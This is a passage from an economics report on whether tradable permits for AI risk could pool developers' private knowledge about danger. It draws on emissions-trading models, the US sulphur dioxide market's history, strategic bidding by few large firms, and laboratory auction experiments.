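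Jia, Xu and Fan (2016) studied announcements from 2006 to 2013 in *The impact of verified emissions announcements on the European Union emissions trading*. On average, the announcements had a significant effect on returns, and the market generally took more than seven days to absorb them. So traders were slow to work out what even public figures meant for the price.

Prices can react to an announcement even if traders had already pooled everything they knew. Some firms may not have known their own final figures until inspectors verified them, so the announcement may have contained information that no trader had. But the inspectors' corrections would have to be large, and mostly in the same direction, to explain a break like the one in 2006. This explanation would be more plausible in an AI market, because the regulator's judgement would help determine the figure and a developer could easily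 guess it wrong.

### How would the knowledge get into the price?

Cantillon and Slechten prove that a fully informative price could exist in their model, but they do not describe the trades that would produce it. At that price, a firm expects to pay the same whether it buys permits now or later, and it chooses its abatement based on the price alone. A firm that learns it will emit more than planned therefore has no reason to buy early. But if no such firm does, it is hard to see what would push the price up.

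There may be no trading procedure that leads to fully revealing prices, which Vives (2014) discusses in *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* as a general weakness of models with such prices. The Grossman–Stiglitz problem also applies. The firms in Cantillon and Slechten's model receive their signals free, but if they had to pay even a little for them, each would prefer to rely on the price.

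Vives offers a solution for markets in which values are partly private. In his model, traders' values for the good differ but are correlated, and each trader has one noisy signal of its own value. His main example is banks bidding for cash from a central bank. The cash is worth more to a bank that badly needs it, but its value also depends on what other banks would pay for it later. A bank can learn about the general level of demand from the price, while its own signal still helps it judge how far its needs differ from other banks'. Banks therefore have a reason to pay for information about themselves and to use it when they bid.

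This works only if the traders' values are not too closely correlated. The more the public already knows, and the more research costs, the weaker the correlation has to be. The paradox returns as the values get closer to being the same for every trader.

AI permits might meet the condition, because a permit is worth more to a developer with a very profitable model, and testing that model would help the developer decide what to bid. But the price would then reflect the developers' average value for a permit, which mixes together expected profits, safety costs and fears.

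Vives also finds that the gap between a real market's price and the price in an infinitely large market is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of traders. By that rule, the gap would be about five times as large with four developers as with 100, even before accounting for strategic bidding by large developers.

*The distribution of information and the price efficiency of markets* finds that prices are efficient when competing insiders each have complete information, and less efficient when different traders hold different pieces of it. Traders take longer to infer what others know when the information is more dispersed. If each AI developer mainly understands its own systems, permit prices would be slow to reflect what the developers know. Prices might sooner reflect knowledge that all the leading developers share, such as a weakness in a common training method.

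### Knowing the assessment and knowing the danger

Cantillon and Slechten write only about emissions, so applying their model to AI is an inference. It requires replacing each firm's emissions with its assessed risk, and assuming that the regulator determines that risk at the end of the year, after inspecting the firm's models. If the regulator instead fixed and published all the figures in January, as in the example at the start of the report, developers would have no private knowledge about that year's totals for the price to pool.

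*Z* is then the industry's total assessed risk minus the cap. With a penalty of $10 million, a permit price of $1.6 million would mean that traders see about a 16% chance that the inspectors' figures will total more than the cap. The price would not show how likely traders think a catastrophe is, or whether they agree with the inspectors about how dangerous the models are.

Official figures for carbon emissions are close to actual emissions. Most European installations calculate their emissions from the materials they use instead of measuring them directly, but the carbon in a fuel largely determines how much carbon dioxide it releases when burned. A firm that knows how much coal it has burned therefore knows its actual emissions and can closely predict the figure inspectors will approve. No comparable calculation links what an AI developer knows about its model to the probability of a catastrophe.

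A developer that knows its system is dangerous can sometimes also predict how inspectors will assess it. Suppose a developer discovers in March that its new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and it knows that inspectors will run the same test in October. If their method gives this ability its proper weight, the developer can expect to need more permits. It has a reason to buy them before others find out, and its purchases could push up the price months before the inspectors report. Outsiders would get an early warning, although they would not know what it was about.

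The developer may also know of a hazard that the inspectors could miss. Suppose traders expect a surplus of 10 permits with a spread of 10, so the price is $1.6 million. One developer then finds a flaw that would add 20 units to its assessed risk if the inspectors discovered it. The table shows what the price would be if it pooled this knowledge and developers did not change their abatement.

| Chance that inspectors find the flaw | Permit price |
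|---|---|
| 0% | $1.6 million |
| 10% | $2.3 million |
| 50% | $5.0 million |
| 100% | $8.4 million |

The flaw is equally dangerous in every row. A much smaller flaw, worth 2.5 units, would also raise the price to $2.3 million if the inspectors were certain to find it. An outsider could not tell from that price whether the flaw was a minor one that the inspectors will catch or a serious one that they will probably miss.

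If the inspectors are sure to miss the flaw, the flaw can affect the permit price only by changing what the developer does. The developer might be afraid enough to hold back its model, which would lower the price, as in the earlier examples. If holding back the model raised the industry's expected surplus from 10 permits to 20 and left the spread at 10, the price would fall from $1.6 million to about $0.2 million.

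Full aggregation would not make the price reflect a fear that the whole industry shares. As Cantillon and Slechten use the term, it means only that traders could not forecast *Z* any better by sharing their information. A shared belief that the regulator's method understates the danger does not help developers forecast *Z* if none of them expects the method to change or changes its own plans.

Better inspections would make the price reflect more of what developers know about the danger, because more of that knowledge would help predict the inspectors' assessments. For hazards that inspectors will find, though, the price could mainly give outsiders earlier notice. It would reveal least about the hazards inspectors miss, where outsiders have the most to learn from developers.

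Climate policy has a similar gap between what a permit covers and the harm it is meant to prevent. In *The Informational Role of Emission Markets*, Lemoine (2026) distinguishes what firms know about their own abatement costs from what people around the world know about their own exposure to climate change. In Cantillon and Slechten's model, knowledge of climate damage does not affect the permit price, just as a power company's beliefs about its smoke do not affect it in the textbook version. That knowledge could affect the price if firms could bank permits and expected the government to tighten a later cap.

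## Could the price reveal fears about AI through bets on future rules?

Suppose developers can bank permits, and the regulator will tighten next year's cap if it learns that AI is more dangerous than it thought. A trader who privately expects that discovery can buy permits now and sell them later for more. Expecting the regulator to act is enough reason to buy, even for a trader who doesn't care about the victims of a catastrophe or expect to lose anything in one.

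Bets on future rules are the best argument that permit prices could reflect beliefs about harm. In the earlier formula, a developer lowers its bid only for losses it would bear itself, which leaves out nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would hurt. Bets on future rules can take harm to those people into account, because the regulator sets the cap on their behalf. A developer that fears a tighter cap also raises its bid, whereas fear of its own losses would lead it to bid less.

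### A market that expects new rules

Lemoine develops the argument for climate policy in a two-period model. Each unit of emissions does the same amount of harm, *d*, but at first nobody knows its size. In an AI market, *d* would be the expected harm to society from one unit of assessed risk. It would be higher than first thought if the regulator's method understated the danger.

Everyone starts with the same estimate of *d*, called *μ*, and the same uncertainty around it. The regulator sets the first cap so that the permit price should average *μ*. Several groups of traders then each receive a private signal of *d* that is right on average but contains an error. They trade permits, and firms choose how much to abate. The regulator learns *d* only after this, from outside the market rather than from the price.

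The regulator then sets the second cap so that permits sell for *d*. At that price, firms cut every unit that costs less to cut than the harm it does, which minimizes the sum of abatement costs and harm.

A permit saved from the first period is therefore worth *d* in the second, so a trader who bought it at the first-period price, *p*₁, gains *d* − *p*₁. Saved permits also grow at the rate of interest, so waiting costs nothing. Traders buy more when they think *d* is far above the price, and less when they are unsure or dislike risk. They also learn from the price, since a surprisingly high one suggests that other groups have had bad news.

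Lemoine adds noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to harm. For example, a company might sell permits because it is short of cash. As in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, this randomness keeps the price from revealing everything, so each group still has a reason to use its own signal.

The price in the first period has three parts. It starts from the estimate that everyone shared, moves part of the way towards the average private signal, and then shifts with the noise traders' purchases:

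*p*₁ = *μ* + *F*(*b* + *β*)(*S* − *μ*) + (1 − *F*)[(*b* + *β*)/*b*]*κθ*

*S* is the average of the private signals, which equals *d* plus their average error. A trader gives weight *b* to its own signal and weight *β* to what it infers from the price. The two weights sum to less than 1 because traders know that signals can be wrong. *θ* is the number of permits the noise traders buy, and *κ* is how much marginal abatement cost rises with each further unit.

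*F* is the fraction of the traders' revised opinion that reaches the price. With *N* groups of traders, it is

*F* = *Nκ*/(*Nκ* + *ρ*)

where *ρ* measures their reluctance to hold permits. It is the product of their dislike of risk, their remaining uncertainty about *d*, and one plus the interest rate. Bold traders push *F* towards 1. So do steep abatement costs, because firms then free up few permits as the price rises, and a small amount of buying moves it a long way.

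### The three developers again

Developers A, B and C started with 180 units of assessed risk in total, and the cap was 100, which gave a price of $40 million. Suppose a catastrophe would cost society $40 trillion. If the regulator's assessments are right, each one-in-a-million unit then carries $40 million of expected harm, so *μ* is $40 million.

Let the shared estimate have a standard deviation of $20 million, and let three groups of traders receive signals with typical errors of the same size. The noise traders' purchases have a standard deviation of about nine permits. If traders dislike risk just enough to make *F* three-quarters, *b* + *β* comes to two-thirds and the formula simplifies. In millions of dollars,

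price = 40 + ½(average signal − 40) + ½(noise traders' purchases)

Now suppose the true risk is one and a half times the assessed risk, so that *d* is really $60 million. The three groups receive signals of 50, 60 and 70, and the noise traders do not trade. The price rises to $50 million. Developers abate 100 units instead of 80, use 80 permits, and leave 20 for traders to save. The next year the regulator learns the true risk and wants a price of $60 million, at which developers will use only 60 permits. Since traders have saved 20, it issues 40. The traders make $10 million on each permit they saved.

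The first-year price moved only halfway from $40 million to $60 million. Traders allowed for errors in the signals, which brought their average estimate to about $53 million, and they wanted a discount for bearing the remaining risk.

An outsider would find the price harder to interpret than the traders would. A price of $50 million could equally mean that the signals averaged 40, as everyone had expected, and that noise traders had bought 20 permits. The informed traders wouldn't push the price back down, because they would suspect from it that other groups had bad news and raise their own estimates to $50 million, leaving them no reason to sell.

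Even so, the price would be useful. An outsider who knew every number in the formula, including the developers' abatement costs, would raise their estimate of *d* from $40 million to about $53 million, and the typical error would shrink from $20 million to $12 million. The price would improve the estimate even if the traders did not care about the harm.

The model also lets traders as a group borrow permits from the second period, so good news can lower the price as easily as bad news raises it. If an AI scheme allowed saving but not borrowing, and nobody had saved any permits, reassuring signals could not push the price below the $40 million that this year's cap requires, so the price would reveal new alarm better than new confidence.

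### When the private knowledge is worth having

Economists usually compare permits with a tax, where the regulator sets the price and firms decide how much to emit. In 1974 Martin Weitzman showed that the better choice depends on whether the marginal cost of abatement rises more steeply than its marginal benefit falls. If every unit does the same harm, as in Lemoine's model, the tax is always better by Weitzman's criterion.

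Lemoine finds that private knowledge about harm can reverse this. In the example, a tax of $40 million would lead developers to abate 80 units, whatever the traders knew. With permits, developers abate 100 units when the signals average $60 million. The extra 20 units cost them $900 million and avoid $1.2 billion of harm. But if noise traders cause the same 20-unit increase when *d* is $40 million, developers spend $900 million to avoid $800 million of harm.

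In this example, permits do better than the tax by an average of $244 million across all the possible signals, errors and noise trades. They gain $400 million by matching abatement to harm and lose $156 million to swings in the price. Permits would still do better here no matter how steeply abatement costs rose.

That is not true for all parameter values. Lemoine proves that a cap always does better than a tax if marginal abatement costs rise slowly enough, because swings in abatement then cost little. A cap also does better at any slope if the harm is uncertain enough or the private signals are precise enough. Otherwise, a tax does better once marginal costs rise steeply enough. The advantage of a tax is limited because firms with very steep costs hardly change their abatement under either policy, while the possible advantage of a cap has no upper limit.

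Pizer and Prest (2020) reached a stronger result by assuming that firms predict policy changes accurately and that the government does what is best for society. Under those assumptions, bankable permits can produce the best possible outcome, while a tax cannot, because this year's tax rate is not linked to next year's. Lemoine describes their traders as having perfect information about damages. In the example, such traders would push the price to $60 million, and developers would abate 120 units in the first year. With imperfect signals, the market captures only part of that benefit and adds volatility. Pizer and Prest also find that more realistic assumptions about how governments set policy shift the advantage back towards a tax.

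Weitzman was more sceptical of banking. In *Prices or Quantities Can Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (2019), he models firms that learn about future costs two periods before regulators do, and either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always beats permits that firms can bank and borrow. But the firms' private knowledge is about costs, so the model doesn't contradict Lemoine's result about harm.

*Inefficiencies of Carbon Trading Markets* (2024) finds that about 10% of firms in the European carbon market trade far more than they should need to each year. These firms tend to buy before the price rises and sell before it falls, which the study attributes to private information. This supports Lemoine's claim that traders profit from what they know, but it doesn't show that they know anything about climate damage. A firm could make the same profits from a good guess about industrial output or a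 tip from a contact in Brussels.

### The regulator has to find out, and then act

In the model, the regulator learns *d* exactly and on time, then sets the right cap for *d*. Both steps are doubtful for AI. A regulator without settled ways to measure the danger might never learn *d*.

One way to relax the assumption, which goes beyond Lemoine's model, is to let the price in the second period follow the harm only partly:

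*p*₂ = *μ* + *λ*(*d* − *μ*) + *u*

Here *λ* measures how far the regulator's response follows the true harm, and *u* stands for everything else that moves the cap, such as elections, lobbying and court rulings. In Lemoine's model, *λ* is 1 and *u* is zero.

As before, *u* has a standard deviation of $10 million and *d* has one of $20 million. If *λ* is 1, differences in harm account for 80% of the variation in next year's price. If *λ* is one half, they account for 50%, and if it is one fifth, only 14%. Traders care about *p*₂, so they would put their effort into whatever predicts it best. With *λ* at one fifth, a safety team that discovers an extra $20 million of harm per unit would have reason to expect the permit price to rise by $4 million. A lobbyist who hears that a strict minister is about to lose office may be able to predict a larger price change.

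*λ* could be low because the regulator can't detect the danger, or because it detects the danger but gives way to industry. The price would look the same in both cases. If *λ* were zero, a price that perfectly pooled everything traders knew would be a good forecast of politics but would contain no information about harm.

### Sulphur dioxide after 2004

The history of the American sulphur dioxide market closely resembles Lemoine's story, because the harm turned out to be much greater than Congress had assumed. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, recall that some studies in 1990 expected the programme's benefits roughly to equal its costs. Over the next decade, evidence mounted rapidly that fine sulphate particles damage people's health. Later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. The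 benefits come to very roughly $6,000 to $12,000 for each of the 10 million tons a year that the programme set out to remove.

Allowance prices stayed stable through most of those discoveries. The law gave the EPA no power to tighten the cap in response to new evidence, so news about health did not necessarily affect the value of an allowance. In 2002 President George W. Bush proposed a bill that would have tightened the cap greatly, but prices did not move at first. Schmalensee and Stavins take this as a sign that traders expected the bill to fail, and it died in committee in 2005.

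The EPA then tried another route. Its Clean Air Interstate Rule of 2005 required power plants in many eastern states to surrender two additional allowances for every ton, which in effect cut the cap by two-thirds. Utilities could save existing allowances for use under the new rule, and their anticipation of it raised prices, as in Lemoine's model. Prices also rose because two hurricanes damaged oil and gas facilities and railway failures cut deliveries of low-sulphur coal.

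The table combines Schmalensee and Stavins's account with clearing prices from EPA's *2008 SO2 Allowance Auction* and its successors for 2009 through 2012. The auction prices are for allowances that buyers could use immediately.

| Date | Event | Dollars per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | EPA auction | 273 |
| 2005 | EPA auction, with a stricter rule expected | 703 |
| 2005 | Market peak | over 1,200 |
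| 2008 | EPA auction | 380.01 |
| 11 July 2008 | Court strikes down the stricter rule | 315, falling to 115 |
| 2009 | EPA auction | 62.00 |
| 2010 | EPA auction | 36.20 |
| 2011 | EPA auction | 2.00 |
| 2012 | EPA auction | 0.56 |

The clearest evidence is the drop in allowance prices in July 2008. A federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had no authority for the unlimited interstate trading the rule relied on, and allowances lost almost two-thirds of their value in one day, even though nobody had learned anything new about the health effects of pollution or the equipment that controls it.

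The allowance price later fell almost to zero, even though regulators were demanding deeper cuts in sulphur dioxide emissions. In 2010 the EPA proposed a replacement rule with separate limits for each state and little trading between them. Plants would have to cut their emissions whether or not they held federal allowances, so the allowances lost most of their use.

*Average prices for spot sulfur dioxide emissions allowances at EPA auction* (US Energy Information Administration, 2011) attributes the fall in prices partly to the knowledge that future rules would make existing allowances worthless. It also lists a weak economy, a switch to natural gas and a growing stock of saved allowances. The EPA's auctions of allowances for use seven years later also suggest that expected rule changes lowered prices. The clearing price in those auctions fell from $131.50 in 2008 to 16 cents in 2011.

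A few buyers bid as though sulphur dioxide were still dangerous. According to EPA, an environmental group at the University of Tampa offered $66.67 each for 15 allowances in 2011, when the clearing price was $2.00. Together with two college economics classes and an acid rain charity, it bought 131 of the 125,000 on sale. Power companies bought the rest, and one of their bids set the price.

Such episodes could also weaken the bets that Lemoine's argument depends on. In *Banking on Allowances*, Fraas and Richardson describe how the EPA repeatedly revised and replaced its emissions markets, and each time had to decide what would happen to the allowances companies had saved. They estimated, as Power Magazine reported, that changes to the sulphur dioxide rules alone wiped out about $3 billion of the value of utilities' allowances. An AI developer that knew this history might hesitate to save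 permits even if it were sure the danger would become known.

### More fear and a lower price

An AI regulator that discovered a serious danger could tighten the cap. It could instead ban the activity, as governments do with products they consider too dangerous to sell, which would make permits worthless. Or it could leave the cap alone and raise its risk assessments, so that developers would need more permits for the same models.

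The second response is less obviously bad for the price. Suppose the regulator triples its assessment of every risk but still issues 100 permits. The permits now cover only a third as much of A, B and C's activity. Cutting the last unit, as originally measured, costs $73 million, up from $40 million. But keeping that unit takes three permits, so each permit is worth only about $24 million. The permit price would rise only if the cost of cutting the last unit more than tripled. For sulphur dioxide, the prospect of surrendering three allowances per ton did coincide with a higher price.

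The next table shows today's price for a permit that developers can use only next year, similar to the EPA's advance allowances. The permit will be worth $40 million then if the rules stay as they are, and $70 million if the regulator cuts the cap from 100 permits to 40. In this example, traders pay exactly what they expect the permit to be worth.

| Developers' estimate of the chance that the danger is high | Chance that the regulator responds if it is | Response | Price today |
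|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | Cuts the cap to 40 | $43.0 million |
| 40% | 50% | Cuts the cap to 40 | $46.0 million |
| 40% | 10% | Cuts the cap to 40 | $41.2 million |
| 20% | 50% | Triples its assessments | $38.4 million |
| 40% | 50% | Triples its assessments | $36.9 million |
| 20% | 50% | Bans the activity | $36.0 million |
| 40% | 50% | Bans the activity | $32.0 million |

Between the first and second rows, developers become twice as worried and the price rises by $3 million, as it should if the argument is right. In the third row, a government friendlier to the industry also takes office that year, and the price falls below its level in the first row even though developers are still twice as worried as they were then.

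If traders expect a ban or higher assessments, *λ* is negative, and more fear lowers the price even though the regulator is as honest and alert as before. An outsider would have to know which response traders expected to tell whether a fall in the price was good or bad news. Traders could also disagree about the response. After the same bad news, those expecting a tighter cap would buy and those expecting a ban would sell, so the price might hardly move.

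*Informationally Efficient Climate Policy* (Lemoine, 2022) proposes a separate instrument, "carbon shares", to reveal more directly what traders know about future climate damage. An ordinary permit will have value next year only if the government still honours it and the market still exists, so the more imminent a catastrophe seems, the less next year's rules add to the permit's price today. A trader who expects a permit to sell for $70 million next year, but sees a 10% chance that a catastrophe will end the market first, will pay at most $63 million for it now.

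## How far would a few large developers distort the price by strategic bidding?

In most of the examples so far, each developer takes the permit price as given. That is reasonable when dozens of utilities trade millions of permits, but a market in AI permits might have only five serious buyers, each large enough to push the price down by asking for fewer permits. Such buyers may bid below their true value to pay less, which economists call bid shading. If developers shade their bids, the price will be too low, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that safety had become cheap or that developers had become afraid.

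### Five equal developers

Karp (2025), in *The role of information and market concentration in regulation*, works out how much firms understate their demand when *n* of them compete for a fixed number of permits. Each firm submits a demand schedule, which lists how many permits it would buy at each price. The regulator sets the price at which total demand equals the number of permits, and every firm pays that price.

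A firm's first permit is worth *v* to it, and each further permit is worth *b* less, because permits save a firm its most expensive abatement first. If the firm ignored its own effect on the price *p*, it would ask for (*v* − *p*)/*b* permits. In Karp's equilibrium, which needs at least three firms, it asks for

[(*n* − 2)/(*b*(*n* − 1))] × (*v* − *p*)

With five firms, each asks for three-quarters of what it would otherwise request at any given price.

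Suppose five identical developers share a cap of 25 permits, *v* is $100 million and *b* is $10 million. If they take the price as given, each buys five permits at $50 million apiece, which is what the fifth permit is worth to it. If they bid strategically, each still gets five permits, but the price falls to about $33.3 million.

The difference arises because a developer that buys one more permit pushes up the price of all its permits. The price would have to rise by about $3.3 million before the other four developers gave one up, which would add about $16.7 million to the cost of the buyer's five permits. The buyer therefore bids only $33.3 million for a permit worth $50 million to it.

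Shading shrinks quickly as the number of bidders grows. In the next table, the industry's total demand stays the same but is divided among more developers.

| Number of equal developers | Permit price |
|---|---|
| 3 | $0 |
| 4 | $25.0 million |
| 5 | $33.3 million |
| 10 | $43.8 million |
| 20 | $47.2 million |
| 100 | $49.5 million |

Suppose every permit becomes worth $5 million more to each of the five developers, perhaps because a cheap safeguard has stopped working. The competitive price rises from $50 million to $55 million, and the strategic price rises from $33.3 million to $38.3 million. If fear instead made every permit worth $5 million less to each developer, both prices would fall by $5 million. An outsider could therefore interpret the change in price correctly without knowing anything about shading. To interpret the level of the price, they would need to know the number of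 developers and how quickly the value of each additional permit fell, so that they could add back the $16.7 million removed by shading.

In Karp's model, the permit price can also carry information about the harm from pollution, because a hidden factor can affect both that harm and the firms' abatement costs. For example, ozone is harder to prevent on sunny days, when more people are outdoors breathing it. The permit price rises one for one with the firms' average cost, so when costs and harm tend to rise together, a higher price is a sign of greater harm. If harm typically rose by half as much as costs, a $5 million rise in the price would suggest $2.5 million more harm per unit.

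Firms don't have to care about the harm for this to work. In Karp's model, they ignore it when they bid, because the cap fixes total pollution whatever they do. In AI, costs and danger might rise together, as in the earlier example of a model that can hide its intentions. But a surge in customer demand would also raise the price, without necessarily making AI more dangerous. To infer the danger from the price, an outsider would have to know how closely costs and danger usually move together, and nobody has the data to estimate that for AI.

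### Unequal developers and secret agreements

Real developers would differ. Suppose one of the five values every permit $10 million more than the others do. In a competitive market, it would buy one more permit than each of them, and every developer's last permit would be worth the same. When developers shade their bids, it buys only three-quarters of a permit more, and its last permit is worth $2.5 million more than theirs. This makes abatement cost the industry more than it needs to. But the price still reflects the developers' average value, so an outsider can correct it for shading as before.

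That correction fails when developers differ in size or secretly coordinate. All firms in Karp's model have the same *b*, so the last two rows of the next table extend that model. The industry's total demand is the same in every row.

| How developers bid | Permit price |
|---|---|
| They take the price as given | $50.0 million |
| Five equal developers bid strategically | $33.3 million |
| Two of the five secretly bid as one | $21.0 million |
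| One developer is four times as large as each of the other four | $20.3 million |

If an outsider saw a price of $21 million and believed that five equal developers were bidding independently, they would add $16.7 million and conclude that the last permit was worth about $38 million. They might attribute the $12 million shortfall to better safeguards or greater fear, when the real cause was a secret agreement between two bidders. Outsiders could learn something about a developer's size from its revenue or computing power, but colluding developers would try to hide their agreement.

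Bidders can also keep prices low without any agreement. *Collusion in Auctions for Emission Permits* (Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues, 2009) tested whether laboratory subjects could raise their profits by colluding, either tacitly or by talking to each other. It compared two kinds of sealed-bid auction with a clock auction, in which the price rises in steps until bidders want no more permits than are on sale. The clock auction raised less money than either sealed-bid auction, whether or not the bidders could talk. A few AI developers that met in the same auction every year would have many chances to learn to bid less competitively.

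### The effect of free permits

Karp's firms buy all their permits from the regulator, so they all want a low price. If the regulator gives permits away instead, some developers become sellers and want a high price. In the example with developers A, B and C, A sold ten permits to B at the competitive price of $40 million each. If all three bid strategically in the way Karp describes, the price rises only to $42.2 million, because A's efforts to raise it nearly cancel B's efforts to lower it. But B buys only five permits, and the price no longer equals either firm's marginal abatement cost, which is about $34 million for A and $50 million for B.

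An auction of all 100 permits would distort the price much more. Each of the three developers would be a large buyer with only two rivals, and by bidding less than they thought the permits were worth, they could push the price down to zero or to any minimum the regulator had set.

*Market power and transferable property rights* (Hahn, 1982) analyses a market in which one firm can influence the price and the others take it as given. The dominant firm sells fewer permits than it would in a competitive market if it is a seller, and buys fewer if it is a buyer. The price therefore depends on how many permits the regulator gave that firm, which would not affect the price in a competitive market. The results below treat A as the dominant firm and B and C as price takers.

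| Free permits given to A, out of 100 | Permit price | Permits A uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $26.7 million | 26.7 |
| 40 | $40.0 million | 40.0 |
| 50 | $43.3 million | 43.3 |
| 100 | $60.0 million | 60.0 |

The price is undistorted only when A receives exactly the 40 permits it would use in a competitive market. It then has no reason to trade, so it gains nothing by moving the price. This is an instance of Hahn's general result that the industry meets the cap at the lowest cost only if the dominant firm starts with exactly as many permits as it will choose to hold. A regulator would need to know A's abatement costs to give it the right number.

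A developer can also profit from buying permits to keep them from a rival. Suppose A expects to earn $2 billion from a new model if it has the market to itself, but only $1.2 billion if a start-up releases a competing model. The start-up needs ten permits and expects a profit of $500 million, so it can pay up to $50 million for each. Stopping the release is worth $800 million to A, so A can pay up to $80 million for each. It outbids the start-up and leaves the ten permits unused.

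Concern that firms would buy permits to exclude competitors was one of the main obstacles to tradable fishing rights along Norway's coast. *Further Results on Permit Markets with Market Power and Cheating* (Malik 2001) shows that a firm with market power may also hold more permits than it needs when some other firms are breaking the rules.

An outsider could see that A had left permits unused. But A might also have done this because it thought the start-up's model was dangerous, or because it was saving permits for a stricter cap. The price would rise in all three cases, though A would be acting out of fear of AI in only one of them.

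### Auctions in the laboratory

Auction rules affect how honestly people bid. Under the unusual rules of the EPA's sulphur dioxide auction, each successful buyer paid its own bid. After the EPA had sold its own allowances, the private seller with the lowest asking price received the highest remaining bid, the seller with the next-lowest received the next-highest, and so on.

A seller therefore had a reason to ask for less than its allowances were worth. Suppose an allowance is worth $100 to a utility and the remaining bids are $150, $130 and $110. By asking for $60, the utility might move to the front of the queue and receive $150. But if the bids turn out lower than it expected, it could sell at a loss.

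Cason (1995), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Seller Incentives in the EPA's Emission Trading*, tested this incentive on students in ten sessions. He reversed the roles to make the rules easier to explain, so students competed to buy a single item. The highest bidder paid a randomly drawn asking price if the bid was at least that high. Overbidding in this game corresponds to a seller asking too little in the EPA's auction.

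For *N* bidders who care only about their average winnings, the theory predicts a bid of 2*N*/(*N* + 1) times the item's value, or 1.5 times with three bidders and 1.71 times with six. Of the 48 students who played against other people, 36 bid more than this on average. Adding bidders increased the overbidding, whereas in Karp's auction it brings bids closer to bidders' true values. With six bidders rather than three, winning bids were 65 cents higher among inexperienced bidders and $1.05 higher among experienced ones, for items worth at most $5.83.

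The students may have bid more than the theory predicted because they were reacting to a few aggressive players. When another 26 students played against computers that followed the theoretical strategy, half the students bid above the prediction and half below. But the prediction was still far above the item's value.

Cason and Plott (1996), in *EPA's New Emissions Trading Mechanism*, ran twelve laboratory markets with human buyers and sellers. In the EPA's auction, both sides misstated what permits were worth to them, and prices were too low. A uniform-price auction, in which everyone trades at one price, produced more honest bids and more accurate prices, and it adjusted faster when conditions changed.

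An outsider trying to follow developers' beliefs would care most about how auction prices respond when those beliefs change. In *Price Discovery in Emissions Permit Auctions*, Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues (2011) tested a similar situation by raising the value of permits for half the bidders without announcing it, which resembles a discovery that only some AI developers have made. In uniform-price and clock auctions, prices rose by roughly the predicted amount. Prices responded more slowly when winners paid their own bids, and most slowly in a version that let bidders revise their bids at any time, partly because they waited until the last moments.

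Most of the auctions also had prices below the predicted level, which Burtraw and colleagues attribute partly to tacit collusion. As in Karp's model with equal firms, the uniform price could be too low and still follow changes in value fairly well. A government may choose its auction rules to get accurate prices. When the consultancy pitt&sherry (2010) tested auction designs in experiments for Australia's proposed carbon market, the government had given efficient price discovery priority over raising revenue.

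### Paying bidders to raise the price

California's carbon market gives sellers a reason to push prices up. The state gives utilities free permits, but they must sell all of these in its auction and buy the permits they need there. Each utility keeps the money from its sales, so one that needs fewer permits than it received gains from a higher price.

Dormady and Healy (2017), in *The Consignment Mechanism in Carbon Markets*, tested this arrangement on 128 students in groups of four. The members of each group competed for 30 permits and together needed between 24 and 36, depending on how much energy they happened to produce. Each missing permit cost $50 in experimental money. With honest bids, permits would have sold for $50 when they were scarce and for nothing when they were plentiful, or about $29 on average.

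| Who had to sell free permits through the auction | Average price | Rounds with a price of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $6.74 | 41% |
| Low emitters only | $5.86 | 35% |
| High emitters only | $15.36 | 25% |
| Everyone | $24.17 | 25% |

When nobody had free permits to sell, bidders kept the price far too low. The average was much closer to $29 when everyone had to sell, but not because bidding was honest. Prices often went above $50, the most any permit could be worth, even in rounds with permits to spare. Half of the bids from low emitters with surplus permits were at least $200. An outsider could not have inferred from a high price in this market that permits were scarce.

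Dormady and Healy report mixed results from two experiments in the 1990s that tested a similar design. One found higher prices than in an ordinary uniform-price auction, though the statistical evidence for the difference was not strong. The other found lower prices than in continuous trading, except when one trader started with all the permits. An AI regulator that adopted California's rules should at least expect developers with spare permits to try to raise the price.

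### Did the EPA auction's flaws matter?

Joskow and colleagues argued that critics of the EPA auction had mistaken it for the whole market. Utilities could also trade privately, and by 1996 far more allowances had changed hands that way than in the auctions. If allowances trade privately at $130, buyers have no reason to bid more in the auction and sellers have no reason to accept less. Private trading therefore keeps the auction price close to the market price, whatever the auction's rules.

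The figures support this. The last column of the table shows how far the average winning bid exceeded the lowest winning bid in the auction of allowances for immediate or earliest use. A small gap means buyers knew the going price and bid close to it.

| Period | Allowances sold in EPA auctions | Allowances traded privately | Gap between average and lowest winning bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to March 1993 | 150,010 | 130,000 | 20.6% |
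| April 1993 to March 1994 | 176,200 | 226,384 | 6.0% |
| April 1994 to March 1995 | 176,400 | 1,466,996 | 1.5% |
| April 1995 to March 1996 | 275,000 | 4,917,560 | 3.2% |

Private sellers offered 324,817 allowances in the auctions over the four years but sold only 2,610, mostly because they asked for too much. The incentive to ask for too little, which Cason had studied, therefore could not have lowered the market price. Joskow and colleagues suggest that some utilities set high asking prices to show their state regulators that they could not have sold their allowances for more.

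The evidence is less clear for the first auctions. In 1993 the EPA's auction cleared at $131, while the trade press reported private sales at $178 and $205, a gap the critics would have predicted. But by about May 1994, private prices had fallen to about the level of the second auction, so the earlier private prices may have been wrong, rather than the auction price.

The laboratory results and the market data are compatible. The experiments show how the EPA's rules affect an auction when there is nowhere else to trade, but participants in the real auction could soon trade elsewhere. Joskow and colleagues concede that the auction's flaws could have mattered more if it had been the only place to trade.

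### Would AI developers have anywhere else to trade?

By late 1994, three brokerage firms were publishing nearly identical prices for sulphur dioxide allowances. A utility that suspected others of shading their bids in the auction could check the price against a private market where more than a million allowances changed hands in a year. An AI permit market might have only a few private deals a year, between the same developers that bid in the auction. Prices in those deals could be distorted for the same reasons as the auction price, so they would not be an independent check. Dividing each permit into a thousand smaller ones would increase the number of trades but not the number of independent buyers.

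Outside investors might reduce the distortion. In the example with five equal developers, an investor could buy permits at $33.3 million and try to resell them to developers for up to $50 million. Competition among such investors would push the auction price up. But they would have to work out that the permits were worth $50 million, which depends on the developers' private costs. They would also have to sell to the same five companies, which could wait for a lower offer if the permits were about to expire. Bankable permits would reduce that risk.

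More trading does not always make bids more informative, either. In *Which performs better under a trader setting, double auction or uniform price*, Kotani, Tanaka and Managi (2015) gave 96 students permits and private abatement costs, and let all of them both buy and sell. Half traded in sealed uniform-price auctions, and the other half traded continuously for three minutes a round, as on a stock exchange.

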